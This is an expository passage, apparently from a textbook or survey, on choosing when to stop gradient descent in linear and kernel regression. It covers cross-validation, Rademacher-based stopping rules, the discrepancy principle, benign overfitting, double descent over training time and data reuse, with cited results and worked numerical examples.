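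Leave-one-out cross-validation nearly removes this bias by training n times, leaving out a different example each time, and testing each predictor on the example left out. Patil, Wu and Tibshirani (2024), in *Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent*, prove that for gradient descent on the squared loss, the largest error of this estimate over all steps tends to zero as the numbers of examples and features grow in proportion. The expected loss at the step it selects therefore approaches the lowest on the path. The true rule need not be linear, but the features and noise must have light tails and the total training time must stay bounded.

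Generalised cross-validation is a substitute that needs only one training run. It divides the training loss by (1 − df/n)², where df is the predictor's degrees of freedom, the sum of the fitted fractions. For ridge regression this is accurate in high dimensions. For gradient descent, Patil and colleagues prove that its estimate is wrong at almost every training time, even when the true rule is linear and the features are independent Gaussians. In their simulation with 3,000 examples and 6,000 features, it was very inaccurate, while the leave-one-out estimate stayed accurate throughout.

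Generalised cross-validation can fail badly when there are more features than examples. Late in training, only the weakest direction is still unfitted. If its eigenvalue is s and the labels have a component a along it, the training loss at time t is about a² exp(−2st)/n and 1 − df/n is about exp(−st)/n. The estimate divides the training loss by the square of 1 − df/n, so the exponentials cancel and it approaches na², which grows with the sample size even if the expected loss does not.

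An extra training example affects ridge regression and gradient descent differently. If we add an example labelled with ridge regression's own prediction, the ridge solution stays the same because the new example already has zero loss. This gives an exact formula for the leave-one-out predictions, which generalised cross-validation approximates. In gradient descent, an example labelled with the final prediction has zero loss at the final step but not at earlier ones, so it changes the path. To keep the path unchanged, we would have to reset the label to the current prediction at every step.

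Patil and colleagues turn this observation into an exact shortcut for gradient descent. With n examples and a similar number of features, running k steps n times takes on the order of n³k operations, while the shortcut takes on the order of n³ + n²k + nk². When n and k are both 1,000, the shortcut takes about 300 times fewer operations. They consider it impractical for large problems because it requires a full eigenvalue decomposition.

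### Local Rademacher complexity

A stopping rule that uses only the training data needs a good estimate of the generalisation gap, and the bound BR/√n is usually too loose. In *Local Rademacher complexities*, Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2005) attribute this to the bound covering the whole set of predictors, when an algorithm that minimises the training loss is likely to pick from a small part of the set where the loss is low.

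Let f* be the best predictor in the set. The local Rademacher complexity at radius r is the Rademacher complexity of the predictors whose mean squared difference from f* is at most r. For squared loss (from here on without the factor ½) and a convex set, a predictor with excess loss Δ has a mean squared difference from f* of at most Δ, so it belongs to the local set of radius Δ.

If the predictor's training loss is also no higher than that of f*, its excess loss is at most its gap minus the gap of f*. Apart from confidence terms, this difference is at most a constant times the local complexity at radius Δ. So Δ appears on both sides of the inequality. A small excess loss implies a small set, which implies a smaller excess loss.

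With d features, the local complexity is at most √(rd/n). Setting r = Δ gives

Δ ≤ constant × √(Δd/n), and hence Δ ≤ constant² × d/n.

The fixed point is the radius at which the two sides are equal. With 10 features, d/n falls from 0.001 at n = 10,000 to 0.00001 at n = 1,000,000, while 1/√n falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

With a norm limit of 1 and many features, the local complexity is, up to a constant,

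√((1/n) Σ_j min(s_j, r)),

where s_j are the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix. Without the cap at r, the sum would be the mean squared input length, and we would be back at the ordinary bound. The cap reduces the contribution of strong directions, because a predictor close to f* can't differ much from it along them.

### A stopping rule from the eigenvalues

Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2014), in *Early Stopping and Non-parametric Regression*, use this formula to choose a stopping time for gradient descent on the squared loss. They work with kernels, functions K(x, x′) that act as inner products between transformed inputs. The rule has four steps:

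1. Compute the n × n matrix with entries K(xᵢ, xⱼ)/n and find its eigenvalues. For K(x, x′) = x·x′, the non-zero ones are the s_j above.
2. Estimate the noise variance σ².
3. Find the last training time before the local complexity at radius 1/t exceeds 1/(2eσt), where e is 2.718….
4. Run gradient descent until that time.

Squaring and rearranging the condition in step 3 makes it easier to interpret. Training continues as long as

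(σ²/n) Σ_j min(1, s_j t) ≤ 0.034/t.

The left-hand side estimates the fitted noise. It is between 1 and 1.6 times the product of σ²/n and the degrees of freedom, and that product is half the average gap for fixed inputs. The right-hand side is proportional to the largest possible loss from signal not yet learnt, which is 0.18/t if the true weights have norm at most 1. The rule therefore stops training when fitted noise might begin to matter more than missing signal. To use it, we must know σ², because we can't work out the noise level from the inputs alone. We must also know the scale of the true function, because the rule assumes that its norm is at most 1.

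For fixed inputs, Raskutti and colleagues prove that the excess loss is at most 1.5/t until the stopping time, when it is at most 12 times the squared critical radius, a fixed point of the kind described above. After the stopping time, the average excess loss is at least a quarter of the left-hand side of the condition, which grows with training time. For new inputs, the excess loss at the stopping time is of order (σ²/n)^(2/3) if the k-th eigenvalue decays like 1/k², and of order σ²m/n if only m eigenvalues are non-zero. No method can improve on these rates for every function of norm at most 1.

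These guarantees leave out constants, which matter in small samples. In the earlier example with n = 10, σ² = 1, eigenvalues 1 and 0.01 and all the signal in the strong direction, the rule stops at t = 0.58. The expected loss there is 1.33, compared with 1.09 at the best time (2.4) and 1.20 at the end of training. With n = 1,000, the rule stops at t = 27. The best time is about 7, but the excess loss at 27 is only 5% above the minimum.

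In their simulations, Raskutti and colleagues fitted a V-shaped function of one variable with 10 to 300 examples, estimating the noise variance from the data. Above 50 examples, their rule had a lower error than two alternatives. One trained on half the examples and stopped when the loss on the other half first rose. The other used Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which for fixed inputs amounts to minimising

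training loss + (2σ²/n) Σ_j (1 − exp(−s_j t)).

The second term is the exact average gap, so this sum equals the expected loss on average. Its minimum still varies from sample to sample, and according to the paper, there is no known guarantee for early stopping based on it.

The comparison somewhat disadvantages the held-out method. Half the data is a large share to withhold from training, a random fluctuation can cause the first rise in held-out error, and the simulation did not include cross-validation. The true function also belonged to the set of functions the kernel describes, and Raskutti and colleagues say that using held-out data might be more robust when it doesn't.

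### Offset complexity and mirror descent

The local argument assumes that the trained predictor belongs to the set we compare it with. Gradient descent has no such constraint, and by the time its training loss is as low as that of f*, the weights may lie outside the norm limit. Vaškevičius, Kanade and Rebeschini, in *The Statistical Complexity of Early-Stopped Mirror Descent*, avoid this difficulty with a different kind of localisation, the offset Rademacher complexity. In the notation of the 2023 journal version, it is

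E_σ [ sup over g of (1/n) Σᵢ (σᵢ g(xᵢ) − γ g(xᵢ)²) ],

where the σᵢ are random signs again, g is the difference between a predictor and the one we compare it with, and γ > 0. A large g can match the random signs better, but it pays a quadratic price. The supremum is therefore finite even with no limit on the weights. For d features it is at most d/(4γn), as Kanade, Rebeschini and Vaškevičius (2023), in *The statistical complexity of early-stopped mirror descent*, calculate. For γ = 1, 10 features and 10,000 examples, that is 0.00025.

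To use this complexity, we need a training loss low enough to cover the quadratic term. For squared loss, gradient flow provides it. Fix any weight vector u, and let D_t be the mean squared difference between the scores of w_t and u on the training inputs. The squared distance ‖w_t − u‖² then falls at exactly the rate

L̂(w_t) − L̂(u) + D_t.

The squared distance starts at ‖u‖² and can't become negative, so this rate must drop to ε or below by time ‖u‖²/ε. If we stop the first time it does, w_t is no farther from u than the starting point was, and the training loss of w_t plus D_t is at most L̂(u) + ε. The D_t term makes the faster rate possible, and the comparison inequality for smooth convex losses doesn't have it.

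The same argument applies to mirror descent, which generalises gradient descent by replacing the squared Euclidean distance with another measure of distance between weight vectors. A suitable measure can favour sparse weights. In a simulation with 200 examples and 100 features, of which 10 mattered, the lowest excess loss during training was nearly ten times smaller with this kind of mirror descent than with gradient descent.

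These results hold for any bounded distribution, whether or not the true rule is linear. However, the stopping time depends on the unknown u, so we can't compute it from the data. Vaškevičius and colleagues say that in practice one would choose it by cross-validation.

### Minimising a Rademacher bound

The rule of Hoang and colleagues needs neither u nor the noise level. It stops at the first minimum of

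average absolute training error + 2C‖w_t‖/√n,

where C² is an upper limit on the mean squared input length. The weights themselves follow gradient flow on the squared loss.

The main test used 10,000 images of handwritten 3s and 5s from the MNIST collection. Hoang and colleagues first trained a small neural network on them, froze its hidden layers, and used the ten outputs of the last hidden layer as features. They then trained a linear predictor on these features from zero. The bound was lowest at step 357 and the test loss at step 356. For 0s and 1s, the minima were at steps 415 and 418.

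| Digits | Test loss at the bound's minimum | Test loss at the end of training | Bound at its minimum | Bound at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 0.1166 | 0.1172 | 0.2138 | 0.2274 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.0582 | 0.0590 | 0.1703 | 0.1713 |

Stopping early has little effect on the test loss, although the stopping times agree closely. For 3s and 5s, it lowers the test loss by 0.0006, or about half a percent. The bound rises by 0.0136 over the same stretch of training, more than twenty times as much.

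The test loss is probably so flat because almost nothing changes for a long time once gradient descent has fitted the two directions with large eigenvalues. The three largest eigenvalues are 1.29, 1.14 and 0.005, and step 357 is a training time of 3.57 on the scale used here. By then gradient descent has fitted 99% and 98% of the first two directions but only 2% of the third, which would take over 14,000 steps to reach one half. A cruder version of the rule stops at step 400, with a test loss of 0.1167.

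The bound of 0.2138 includes a confidence term of 0.0814. It has two faults as a guarantee. First, the theorem requires a limit on the norm that is fixed before training, but the proof uses the norm of the trained weights without correcting for the fact that it is known only afterwards. With a grid of limits in steps of 10%, this correction would add at most about 0.07 to the bound. The second fault is harder to fix. The features come from a network trained on the same images, so the set of predictors depends on the sample, which the theorem doesn't allow for.

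The rule also fails when there are more features than examples, because the sum then starts to rise almost immediately. For labels of ±1, we can work out when this happens. The first movement of the weights is along (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ. Per unit of distance, it lowers the training error by the length of this vector and raises the norm term by 2C/√n. Training gets started only if

‖(1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ‖ > 2C/√n.

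If the labels were coin flips, the vector's typical length would be C/√n, so the signal must make it at least twice that long.

One of the paper's simulations has two Gaussian classes centred at distance 2 from the origin, with unit variance in every direction. With 512 examples and 256 features, the length is about 2.1, above the threshold of 1.4, so training starts. With 1,024 features, the length would be about 2.4, below the threshold of about 2.8, and the rule would return w = 0. The rule can also stop at step 0 when there are fewer features than examples, as it did for inputs with a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, 256 features and 512 examples. With 16,384 examples, it stopped at step 45, one step before the test loss was lowest.

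### The discrepancy principle

The true weights have a mean squared error of about σ² on the training sample, so weights with a lower training loss must have fitted some noise. The discrepancy principle, a classical rule from the theory of inverse problems, stops training when the root-mean-square training error first falls to κσ, where κ is a safety factor slightly above 1.

Jahn, Pillaud-Vivien and Schertzer (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Early Stopping for SGD via the Discrepancy Principle*, analyse this rule for stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size. Earlier results for this algorithm showed that the rule eventually stops and that the weights converge as the noise vanishes, but not how large the error is at the stopping point. The new theorem bounds the average squared error in the weights by a constant times

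ρ^(2/(2r+1)) σ^(4r/(2r+1)),

where r measures how strongly the true weights concentrate in strong directions and ρ measures their size. If the spectrum has an eigenvalue at the relevant scale, no method can guarantee a better rate in σ and ρ. The rule itself uses neither r nor ρ. The average number of steps is also of the same order as with a stopping time chosen in full knowledge of both.

The theorem allows any label errors whose root-mean-square size is at most σ, including worst-case errors. Such errors need not average out, so the bound doesn't shrink as the sample grows. The theorem also requires the eigenvalues to decay faster than 1/j, and r to be below ½ by a margin that depends on how fast they decay.

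Random sampling of examples keeps the training error slightly above the level full-batch gradient descent would reach, so the safety factor κ must allow for this. The theorem requires κ > 1/(1 − ν), where ν is proportional to the step size and can be at most ¼, so κ must exceed 4/3 at the largest permitted step. In the paper's simulations, a factor barely above 1 could delay stopping for a long time or prevent it within the allotted steps.

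A large safety factor is harmless when the signal is much stronger than the noise, but not in the case with ten examples. For full-batch gradient descent on the average training loss, the rule with κ = 1.33 would stop at t = 0.11, where the expected loss is 1.80, hardly better than the untrained predictor's 2.00. With κ = 1, it would stop at t = 1.2, where the expected loss is 1.14.

Checking the stopping rule requires the errors on all n examples, which stochastic gradient descent otherwise avoids computing. Jahn and colleagues suggest updating these errors from a stored matrix of inner products, or checking the rule only once per pass through the data.

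### What each rule must know

| Rule | Must know in advance | Main cost or limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss | Nothing | Fewer training examples |
| Leave-one-out cross-validation | Nothing | Up to n extra training runs |
| Stein's estimate | Noise variance | Describes fixed inputs only |
| Local Rademacher rule | Noise variance; limit on the norm of the true function | Conservative in small samples |
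| Absolute error plus norm term | Limit on the typical input length | Stops at once if the signal is weak |
| Discrepancy principle | Noise level | Errors on all training examples |

Without held-out examples, it is hard to choose when to stop without knowing the noise level. Jahn and colleagues cite a classical result that, if the label errors may be arbitrary, no rule can guarantee convergence without this knowledge. If the errors are random, some rules don't need the noise level, and cross-validation is one way to exploit the randomness. In *When Does ℓ2-Boosting Overfit Benignly?*, Su, Li and Liu (2026) propose a stopping rule for a method that repeatedly adjusts the weight of the feature most correlated with the remaining error. They call the rule tuning-free, but its stopping time depends on the noise floor.

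A wrong noise level affects the rules very differently. The next table shows the results of applying three of them to the averages in the ten-example case, with the correct noise variance of 1 and with an estimate of 0.5.

| Rule | Stops at, σ² = 1 | Expected loss | Stops at, σ² taken as 0.5 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein's estimate | 2.4 | 1.09 | 69 | 1.13 |
| Local Rademacher rule | 0.58 | 1.33 | 0.82 | 1.23 |
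| Discrepancy principle, κ = 1 | 1.2 | 1.14 | never | 1.20 |

Stein's estimate stops far too late, but the expected loss rises only slightly, because the extra training does little except slowly fit the weak direction. The local Rademacher rule even improves, since it was stopping too early. The discrepancy principle never triggers a stop, because it requires the average training loss to reach 0.5, and that loss never falls below 0.80.

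## When does training to the end do no harm?

Training to the end does almost no harm when the inputs vary slightly in a very large number of directions that don't matter for prediction. Gradient descent can then fit the noise in every training label through tiny changes to many weights, and these changes nearly cancel on new inputs. In this case, called benign overfitting, the training loss falls to zero while the expected loss stays close to the noise variance σ², so the gap is about σ².

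### Hiding noise in weak directions

With more features than examples, many weight vectors fit the training labels exactly. Gradient descent from zero converges to the shortest of them, the minimum-norm interpolator. Each step adds a weighted sum of training inputs, so the weights stay in the span of those inputs. Any other interpolator has an extra component perpendicular to the span, which makes it longer without changing any training score.

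Suppose there are 1,000 examples with noise variance 1. One strong direction has variance 1 and a true weight of 1, and 100,000 weak directions have variance 0.0001 each and contain no signal. The weak part of each input has a squared length of about 10, but the weak parts of two different inputs have an inner product of about 0.03. Adding εᵢ/10 times the weak part of input i to the weights therefore fits an error εᵢ in its label, because it changes the score of example i by εᵢ and barely affects the others. Doing this for all 1,000 examples adds about 100 to the squared weight norm. On a new input, the added weights produce a random score with variance 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01.

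The table gives approximate averages, with the loss as mean squared error.

| Training time | Training loss | Expected loss | Gap | Weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.000 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 1.001 | 0.13 | 1.2 |
| 70 | 0.25 | 1.004 | 0.75 | 5.1 |
| no limit | 0 | 1.011 | 1.01 | 10.1 |

After t = 7, the gap and the weight norm both grow about eightfold, but the expected loss rises by only 0.01, so overfitting is benign here in the sense that it does little harm. Stopping at t = 7 is still better, with about a tenth of the excess loss from training to the end.

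The weak directions also act as a norm penalty on the strong one. Fitting residuals r through the weak directions adds about ‖r‖²/10 to the squared norm, so the shortest interpolator minimises the sum of this term and the squared weight in the strong direction. The strong direction therefore gets the same weight as it would under ridge regression with λ = 10/1,000 = 0.01, although the training loss contains no penalty.

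Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, find the general conditions. Let s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … now be the variances of the inputs over the whole distribution. For the directions after the k-th, there are two effective ranks:

r_k = (Σ s_i) / s_{k+1} and R_k = (Σ s_i)² / Σ s_i², with all sums over i > k.

If the remaining variances are equal, both ranks are the number of remaining directions. Uneven variances make them smaller. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a certain constant times n. The first k* directions count as strong and the rest as weak. If k* is small compared with n, label noise adds an excess loss of

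σ² (k*/n + n/R_{k*}),

up to constant factors in both directions. The strong directions fit noise as in ordinary regression, at a cost of σ²/n each, and the second term comes from the weak directions. In the example these terms are 0.001 and 0.01. If k* is at least a fixed fraction of n, the average excess loss is at least a constant times σ², however large the sample.

Recovering the signal also requires the total variance to be small compared with n times the largest variance. If the weak variances in the example summed to 1,000 instead of 10, the implied penalty would be λ = 1, and the interpolator would learn only half of the true weight.

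### Which inputs allow it

Benign overfitting needs variances that fall slowly enough to leave many weak directions but still have a small sum. In infinitely many dimensions these requirements almost conflict. If the i-th variance is i^(−α) with α > 1, then r_k is about k/(α − 1). Then r_k reaches a multiple of n only when k is proportional to n, so the harm from fitting noise does not disappear as n grows. Among variances of the form i^(−α) (ln(i + 1))^(−β), Bartlett and colleagues show that only α = 1 with β > 1 is benign, and even then k*/n shrinks only like 1/ln n.

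The conditions are much easier to meet in finitely many dimensions. Suppose the variances decay exponentially, but each of p directions also has a small extra variance e. Overfitting is then benign if p is much larger than n and the total extra variance ep is much smaller than n, but not exponentially small. If the extra variance is too small, gradient descent fits the noise through the exponentially decaying directions instead, and the number of these that it uses grows like ln(n/(ep)).

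Cheng (2026), in *Dimension-free spectral laws and the risk of spectral filters*, relates this to the matrix of inner products between training inputs. The weak directions can act as a uniform penalty only if their part of this matrix is close to a multiple of the identity. In the benign infinite-dimensional case, nearly all of the full matrix's eigenvalues approach a common value as n grows, though their relative spread shrinks only like 1/ln n. Under a power law, the eigenvalues stay spread out.

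Early stopping works for a much wider range of inputs than training to the end does. In *Towards Data-Algorithm Dependent Generalization*, Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2022) prove that for input variances i^(−α) with α > 1, the excess loss tends to zero if the training time grows with n but more slowly than n. For benign inputs, the range of good stopping times has no upper limit. In a simulation with variances 1/i², the error at the end of training was more than 100 times the lowest error reached during training.

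This theorem's limit of n on the training time t is sufficient but not necessary. The variance formula for fixed inputs gives fitted noise of order σ²t^(1/α)/n, which stays small until t approaches n^α. With α = 2 and 1,000 examples, that is a training time of about a million.

### A threshold for label noise

Benign overfitting only means that the final predictor is good, and an earlier one may still be better. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* determines exactly whether one is, for a single model. The inputs are uniform on a sphere, and their dimension grows in proportion to n. A fraction ε of the training labels are coin flips, and the others are the sign of a linear score. Gradient flow on the squared loss fits a kernel predictor to these labels, and the test error is the share of new inputs on which the predictor disagrees with the sign of the linear score.

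In this limit the kernel matrix is, in effect, a multiple of the inner products between the inputs plus a multiple of the identity. The first part learns the rule. The second comes from the kernel's nonlinear terms, and allows the predictor to fit each label separately, as the weak directions do in the example above. Let ρ be the ratio of the second multiple to the first. At the end of training, the predictions on new inputs are the same as those of ridge regression with a penalty proportional to ρ. The critical value is

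ρ_c = π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1.

If ρ is at least ρ_c, the test error falls until the predictor has fitted every label, including the random ones. If ρ is smaller, the test error is lowest at a finite time. ρ_c rises with label noise, from 0.94 when 10% of the labels are random to 5.3 when 50% are. In the paper's main example, ρ is 1.89, so training to the end is best if at most 26.3% of the labels are random. The number of examples per input dimension does not affect this threshold.

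The formula is the same as the condition under which an explicit penalty is strong enough to make early stopping useless. A linear score can explain a share (1 − ε)² · 2/π of the label variance. The rest acts as noise, even when no labels are random, because the sign function is nonlinear. The critical value ρ_c is the ratio of this noise to the explained part, so it corresponds to the best ridge penalty.

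Below ρ_c, adding the missing penalty explicitly gives the lowest test error available to any kernel in the family at any training time. Early stopping comes close to this error but can't reach it. For the kernel with ρ = 1.89, early stopping's advantage over full training is mostly a few tenths of a percentage point. Above ρ_c, training to the end is the best choice for a given kernel, but the implied penalty is too strong, so another kernel would do better. At ρ_c, the final predictor reaches the lowest error without an explicit penalty.

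The paper also trains networks on 5,600 photographs of cats and dogs and 1,400 randomly labelled photographs of cars. Small or shallow networks got worse at telling cats from dogs as they fitted the cars. Larger and deeper ones performed best after they had fitted every random label. The kernel theory shows that this behaviour is possible, but not how training a network produces it.

### Expected loss with two dips

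The expected loss can also fall, rise and fall again during training, as an earlier two-direction example showed. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (Heckel and Yilmaz, 2020) explains this double descent over training time in linear regression as a sum of U-shaped curves, one for each direction, with minima at very different times.

Suppose we have ten examples with noise variance 1 and two directions, a strong one with eigenvalue 1 and a weak one with eigenvalue 0.01. The signal in the strong direction accounts for 0.1 of the initial loss, and the signal in the weak direction accounts for 0.3.

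| Training time | Expected loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.400 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1.346 | 0.10 |
| 3.5 | 1.374 | 0.20 |
| 139 | 1.175 | 0.35 |
| no limit | 1.200 | 0.40 |

As before, someone who stopped at the first rise would miss most of the possible improvement.

Double descent over time occurs in this example with only two parameters for ten examples. This doesn't fit an earlier conjecture that the effect occurs because training longer is like using a larger model, whose expected loss can have a second descent once it has more parameters than examples. Heckel and Yilmaz show that changing the step sizes can remove the effect by making every direction reach its best point at the same time. Here, a step size 200 times larger in the weak direction lowers the best expected loss from 1.175 to 1.125. Calculating the right step sizes requires knowing the signal and noise in each direction, so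 in practice one would tune them. In two convolutional networks, adjusting the step sizes of different layers removed the double descent and improved the best early-stopped performance.

Two dips also make the best stopping time sensitive to small changes in the problem. Raising the noise variance in the example raises the later dip faster than the earlier one. At a variance of about 2.4, the two dips are equally deep, and the best stopping time jumps from about 80 to less than 1.

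Cheng finds similar jumps with infinitely many directions by numerically evaluating exact risk formulas at different sample sizes. In one case, the best stopping time jumps between two finite values as the sample grows. In another, training to the end is best for small samples, but stopping at a finite time is best for larger ones. With variances i^(−1.05) and very little label noise, training to the end was best at every sample size tested, up to 512. Such variances are not benign as n tends to infinity, so the asymptotic classification does not determine whether to stop early with a few hundred examples. Cheng leaves a theory of these jumps to future work.

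### Improvement long after fitting

Classifiers, too, can improve long after they fit the training data. Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, study linear classifiers with score w·x + b, where b is the intercept. The training data are separable, the loss is exponential, and the maximum-margin boundary passes through the origin, so the ideal intercept is zero.

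Early in training, all examples influence the intercept b, which stays near zero if the classes are the same size. Later the support vectors dominate, and if one class has more of them, b moves towards about half the logarithm of the ratio of the two counts, or 0.14 when one class has a third more. The boundary's distance from the origin is |b|/‖w‖, so the boundary first moves away as b grows, then slowly returns as the weight norm ‖w‖ grows like ln t. The time this return takes grows exponentially with the final intercept.

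In experiments with two features and inputs in a square of side 10, the delay was large only for test points within 0.01 of the true boundary. Accuracy on these points fell to 50% and recovered only after about a million passes over the data. Accuracy on ordinary test points came close to 100% within about 100 passes, because very few of them lie in the misclassified strip. Vedantam and colleagues say they do not observe the usual form of grokking, in which test accuracy jumps long after the network has fitted the training data.

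A sharper late improvement can occur when we weaken a penalty instead of training for longer. *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (Kur, Rugina and colleagues, 2026) studies regression in which only some features matter. With noise-free labels and an L1 penalty, the error in the weights falls much faster than the training error just before the model fits the training data exactly. The improvement is smaller for penalties closer to the Euclidean norm and for signals spread over more features.

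They also construct a family of norms for which a small change in one setting switches the solution from recovering the true weights to being no better than w = 0. The training error is essentially zero in both cases.

### A linear example where uniform convergence fails

Benign overfitting is a problem for bounds that cover every predictor in a set. Shrinking the set to the predictors that gradient descent produces does not always fix these bounds. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) construct a linear counterexample in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*.

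Each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal part is 2yu, where y is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part consists of D independent Gaussian features with variance 32/D. Training takes one gradient step, which gives w = Σ yᵢxᵢ.

The signal contributes 4 to the correct score of every example, training or new. On a training example, the noise features contribute about another 32, because the weights contain that example's own noise. On a new example, they contribute a random amount of size 32√(n/D), which is about 1 when D = 1,000n. The predictor then classifies all the training examples correctly and misclassifies about 4 in 100,000 new ones, so its gap in the error rate is almost zero.

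If we reverse the sign of every noise feature in the training set and keep the labels, the correct scores change from about 36 to about 4 − 32 = −28, so the predictor gets every example wrong. But Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed sample was as likely as the original. A uniform convergence bound may exclude a share δ of all samples, but it must exclude the same samples for every predictor. If δ is at most ¼, then for at least half of all samples, both the sample and its reversed version remain. For a typical one of these, the bound must cover a predictor whose error is 0% on average and 100% on the reversed sample, so the bound can't be much below 1.

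The same trick shows that the Rademacher complexity of the errors is about ½. For any pattern of random signs on a sample, reversing the noise features of the examples with a plus sign and training on the result gives a predictor that makes errors on exactly those examples in the original sample. The bound on the average worst gap is therefore about 1, even though every predictor in the set has an expected error near zero. The norm-based margin bound does no better. Its main term is 1.9 for every n, because the weight norm is about 6√n, the inputs have length about 5.7 and the training scores are about 36.

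The failure concerns bounds on the difference between training loss and expected loss in either direction. On the reversed sample, the training error is far above the expected error, which is harmless, and a bound on only the expected loss minus the training loss could still be small. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge this, but say that existing techniques bound both directions and are hard to make one-sided. Their result also leaves open whether uniform convergence works when training includes an explicit norm penalty.

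A related problem occurred in networks trained on handwritten digits with one example per step. As the number of training examples n grew, the test error fell like n^(−0.43), but two norm-based bounds rose at least as fast as n^0.68 because the weights moved farther from their starting point. The problem was less severe with larger batches.

### Uniform convergence for interpolators

In regression with noisy labels, an interpolator has a gap of at least the noise variance σ², so no valid bound on its gap can tend to zero. A useful bound has to show that the expected loss is close to σ², so even an extra factor of 2 would make it too loose. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) achieves this for Gaussian data by considering only weight vectors that have zero training loss and a norm of at most B.

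The first step bounds the worst expected loss in this smaller set. Let T be the sum of the variances of the weak directions. If there are few strong directions and the weak ones have a large enough effective rank, every such interpolator has an expected squared error of at most about

B²T/n.

This is the square of B√T/√n, which is the usual bound on the Rademacher complexity with only the weak directions counted. The second step shows how short an interpolator can be. With high probability, there is one of norm at most about

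B = ‖w*‖ + σ√(n/T),

where w* is the true weight vector. The minimum-norm interpolator is at least as short. Substituting this B into the first bound gives

expected loss ≤ about (σ + ‖w*‖√(T/n))².

When T is small, fitting the noise takes a longer weight vector, but each unit of length adds less to the bound, and the two effects cancel to leave exactly σ. The expected loss therefore tends to σ² if ‖w*‖√(T/n) tends to zero.

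In the example with 100,000 weak directions, T = 10 and B = 1 + 10 = 11. Ignoring correction factors that tend to 1, the bound is 1.21, and the actual expected loss is 1.011. The usual norm term 2GBR/√n, with the root-mean-square input length in place of R, would be about 4.6, more than twice the loss of w = 0, even if no prediction error exceeded 1.

Restricting the set to interpolators matters as much as limiting their norm. Suppose we reverse the weak features of every training input in this example, as in Nagarajan and Kolter's construction. The trained weights then subtract each label error instead of adding it, so every residual is about 2εᵢ and the loss on the reversed sample is about 4. A bound on the difference between test loss and sample loss in both directions would have to be at least about 3. But the trained weights do not interpolate the reversed sample, so a bound restricted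 to interpolators doesn't have to cover that case.

The result also applies to interpolators whose norm is slightly larger than necessary. Raising the norm limit by 10% raises the bound by 21%. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* extends the argument to other norms, replacing √T with the typical size of the weak features in the dual norm. The result does not contradict Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem, which concerns classification and differences in both directions. The result shows that norm-based arguments can explain benign overfitting in linear regression if they use the fact that the training loss is zero.

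### Repeated passes over the same data

When data are limited, we often have to choose how many passes to make over them. One pass of stochastic gradient descent over n examples with step size η gives a training time of ηn, and training becomes unstable if η is too large. If one pass can't reach the best stopping time, further passes help even though they add no information.

Lin, Wu and Bartlett (2025), in *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse*, calculate when the loss from fitted noise catches up with the loss from unlearnt signal. Suppose the i-th variance is i^(−a), and the signal in the i-th direction contributes about i^(−b) to the initial loss, with a > b > 1. By training time t, gradient descent has fitted roughly the first t^(1/a) directions. The unlearnt signal adds about t^(−(b−1)/a) to the loss, and the fitted noise adds about t^(1/a)/n. The two are equal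 at t = n^(a/b), which is longer than a single pass allows.

For a = 3 and b = 2, one pass gives an excess loss of order n^(−1/3), while about √n passes give n^(−1/2). With 10,000 examples, about 100 passes give an excess loss roughly 4.6 times smaller than after one pass, ignoring constants. Beyond that point, the fitted noise outweighs the remaining signal. If a is smaller than b, the signal lies mostly in strong directions, and one pass is enough to reach the best stopping time.

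The same choice arises in training language models when computing power grows faster than the supply of text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models repeatedly on a fixed set of 200 million tokens (word fragments). With standard settings, more passes and larger models eventually raised the loss on new text. They fixed this with much stronger weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step and, in plain gradient descent, is equivalent to a norm penalty. At the best value, about 30 times the usual one, the loss kept falling as the models grew. Linear regression behaves similarly when the penalty is at least as strong as the best ridge penalty, but no theorem extends that result to language models.
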